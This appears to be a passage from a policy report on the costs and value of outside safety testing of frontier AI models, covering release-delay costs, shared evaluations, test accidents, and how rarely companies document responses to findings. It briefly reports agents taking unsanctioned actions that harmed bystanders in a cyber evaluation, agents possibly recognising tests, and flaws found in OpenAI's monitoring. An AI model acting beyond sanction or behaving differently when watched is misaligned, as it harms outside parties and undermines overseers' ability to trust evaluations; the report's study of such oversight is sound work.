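White House advisers including David Sacks, a venture capitalist, have warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The worry is reasonable, but the loss from a delay is very hard to estimate, even for the developer.

Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion a year more than the one it replaces, and half of that is profit. If the model will become obsolete on the same date whenever it is released, a 30-day delay loses a month of sales for good and costs the developer about $82 million. If the delay only moves a year's worth of profit back by 30 days, and the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, it costs about $8 million. Both assumptions are plausible. The developer could lose far more than either figure if a competitor releases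 a similar model during that month and keeps the customers.

A delay can also cost the developer more or less than it costs society. When a customer switches to a rival's model, the developer loses the whole sale, but the customer may lose very little. But a useful model can benefit people by much more than they pay for it, and the developer's accounts won't show that. If the model is dangerous, a delay may do more good than harm.

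It also matters whether a regulator counts all the days an outside test takes or only the days it delays the release. A test that runs while the developer is still finishing its own may not delay the release at all, while one that begins only when everything else is ready delays it by the test's full length.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on release (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). If a test finds a problem that takes the developer three weeks to fix, the formula for a test's value already counts that delay in D, the cost of holding the model back. Adding the delay to the cost of the test as well would count it twice and understate the test's value.

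### Sharing tests

Much of the cost of a good test is in designing it, so the cost per model falls when testers reuse it. If a test cost $3 million to design and $500,000 to run, testing one model would cost $3.5 million, but testing six would cost $1 million each. Testers can also reuse human results. For example, Anthropic can compare later models with the 57 skilled people who attempted Dyno's RNA challenge.

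Countries could share the cost in the same way. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* proposed that developers test their models once and share the results with a network of government institutes in 10 countries. Scale AI, a testing company, would gain business from this, but governments would save money. If 10 governments each ran the same $3 million evaluation, they would spend $30 million to learn roughly what one of them could have learned for $3 million.

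The danger is that one flawed test would mislead all 10. Two or three evaluations by teams with different methods would reduce that risk and still cost much less than 10 would. The American and British institutes have already agreed to share research and testing, and they assessed Kimi K3 together.

Tests also become less useful over time. By 29 October, less than two months after Epoch published its results, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems (Epoch AI, 2026). Later models may learn the published solutions in training. A weapons test can stay secret for longer, but each additional institute that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

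### Accidents during tests

Testing sometimes harms people who had nothing to do with it, such as those whom agents acted against during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation. Private testers and developers have had similar accidents, so the risk exists whoever runs the tests.

After the year's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR. The expansion may reveal weaknesses in the companies' own test environments, but it will also mean more tests.

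The basic precautions are to cut the test machines off from the internet, give agents imitation services to attack, and have someone watch the run and stop it if necessary. All of these take staff time, and isolation can make a test less accurate. An agent that finds only imitation websites may more easily recognise that it is being tested, or may fail at something it could have done on the real internet. A regulator would therefore have to accept somewhat less accurate tests in return for safety, particularly when it switches a model's safeguards off.

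Nobody yet knows how much accidents add to the average cost of an evaluation. The institute's agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs, but that figure comes from a single cyber challenge and would be a poor guide to other tests. Most question sets give a model no tools it could use to harm anyone.

### What companies did about 179 findings

The best evidence on whether developers act on outside findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

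Most of these gave companies nothing to fix. The researchers kept 211 findings that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

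The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on more findings than these figures show. A developer might fix a problem quietly to avoid drawing attention to it, or fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the share of significant findings they acted on would rise from 14% to 57%. Evaluators may also report their worst findings privately before a release, and the study would then miss both the finding and the fix. But a regulator can't rely on undisclosed fixes, and the companies could easily have documented them.

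In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic found worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies said the models they released after the tests had improved. The tests may have contributed to the improvements, or the companies may have been making them anyway.

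In some more encouraging cases, developers have acknowledged problems that outside evaluators found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, according to Transformer. OpenAI also acknowledged the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, though its fixes remain unverified.

Governments have also acted forcefully without relying much on tests. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations apparently had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

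### Testing without the power to compel

The formula for a test's value assumed that the regulator always acts on an alarm. If it acts only some of the time, whether the alarm is true or false, the value shrinks in proportion. Let a be the chance that someone acts:

V = a[πs(L − D) − (1 − π)fD]

In the example, a test worth $51 million when a is 100% is worth only about $7 million when a is 14%, the share of significant findings in the Belfer study that had a documented response. That share is not an estimate of a, since it leaves out undocumented fixes, but the calculation shows how much a test's value depends on the response to its findings. A test that cost $35 million would be worth running only if a were at least 68%, while about 10% would be enough for a test that cost $5 million.

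Critics argue that testing needs legal powers behind it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). Developers also largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

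*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluations are harmful, partly because they shift the burden of proof away from companies. If a developer may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger, the evaluator has to prove that the model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. CDT makes a milder version of this point, warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

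This is a good objection to treating a clean result as permission to release a model. But legislatures can decide who bears the burden of proof, and they could require a developer to pass an outside test before release. Without outside evaluations, a developer that had to show its model was safe could offer only its own evidence.

Defenders of testing reply that findings can be useful even when nobody is required to act on them. Publication lets customers choose a safer model or add their own safeguards, and an early warning gives the owners of vulnerable software time to repair it. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation. In the Belfer study, 40 of 211 findings affected policy, which also supports the defenders' view, though it is a small share.

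The reply depends on testers being able to publish their findings or on someone in government listening to them. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it implemented a new executive order. The centre had not resumed publishing by November. It can still inform other agencies, but customers and outside researchers learn nothing from its work, and developers have no legal duty to act on it.

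Lawmakers who don't want testers to block releases could still require developers to respond publicly to every serious finding. By a fixed date, the developer would have to say whether it had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and the evaluator would then check any claimed fix. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures of this kind, based on those in industries such as medicines and transport. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire auditors but not to follow their recommendations, whereas the European Commission can already order some changes. Having to respond would cost a developer much less than a delayed release, and the regulator could punish a false response.
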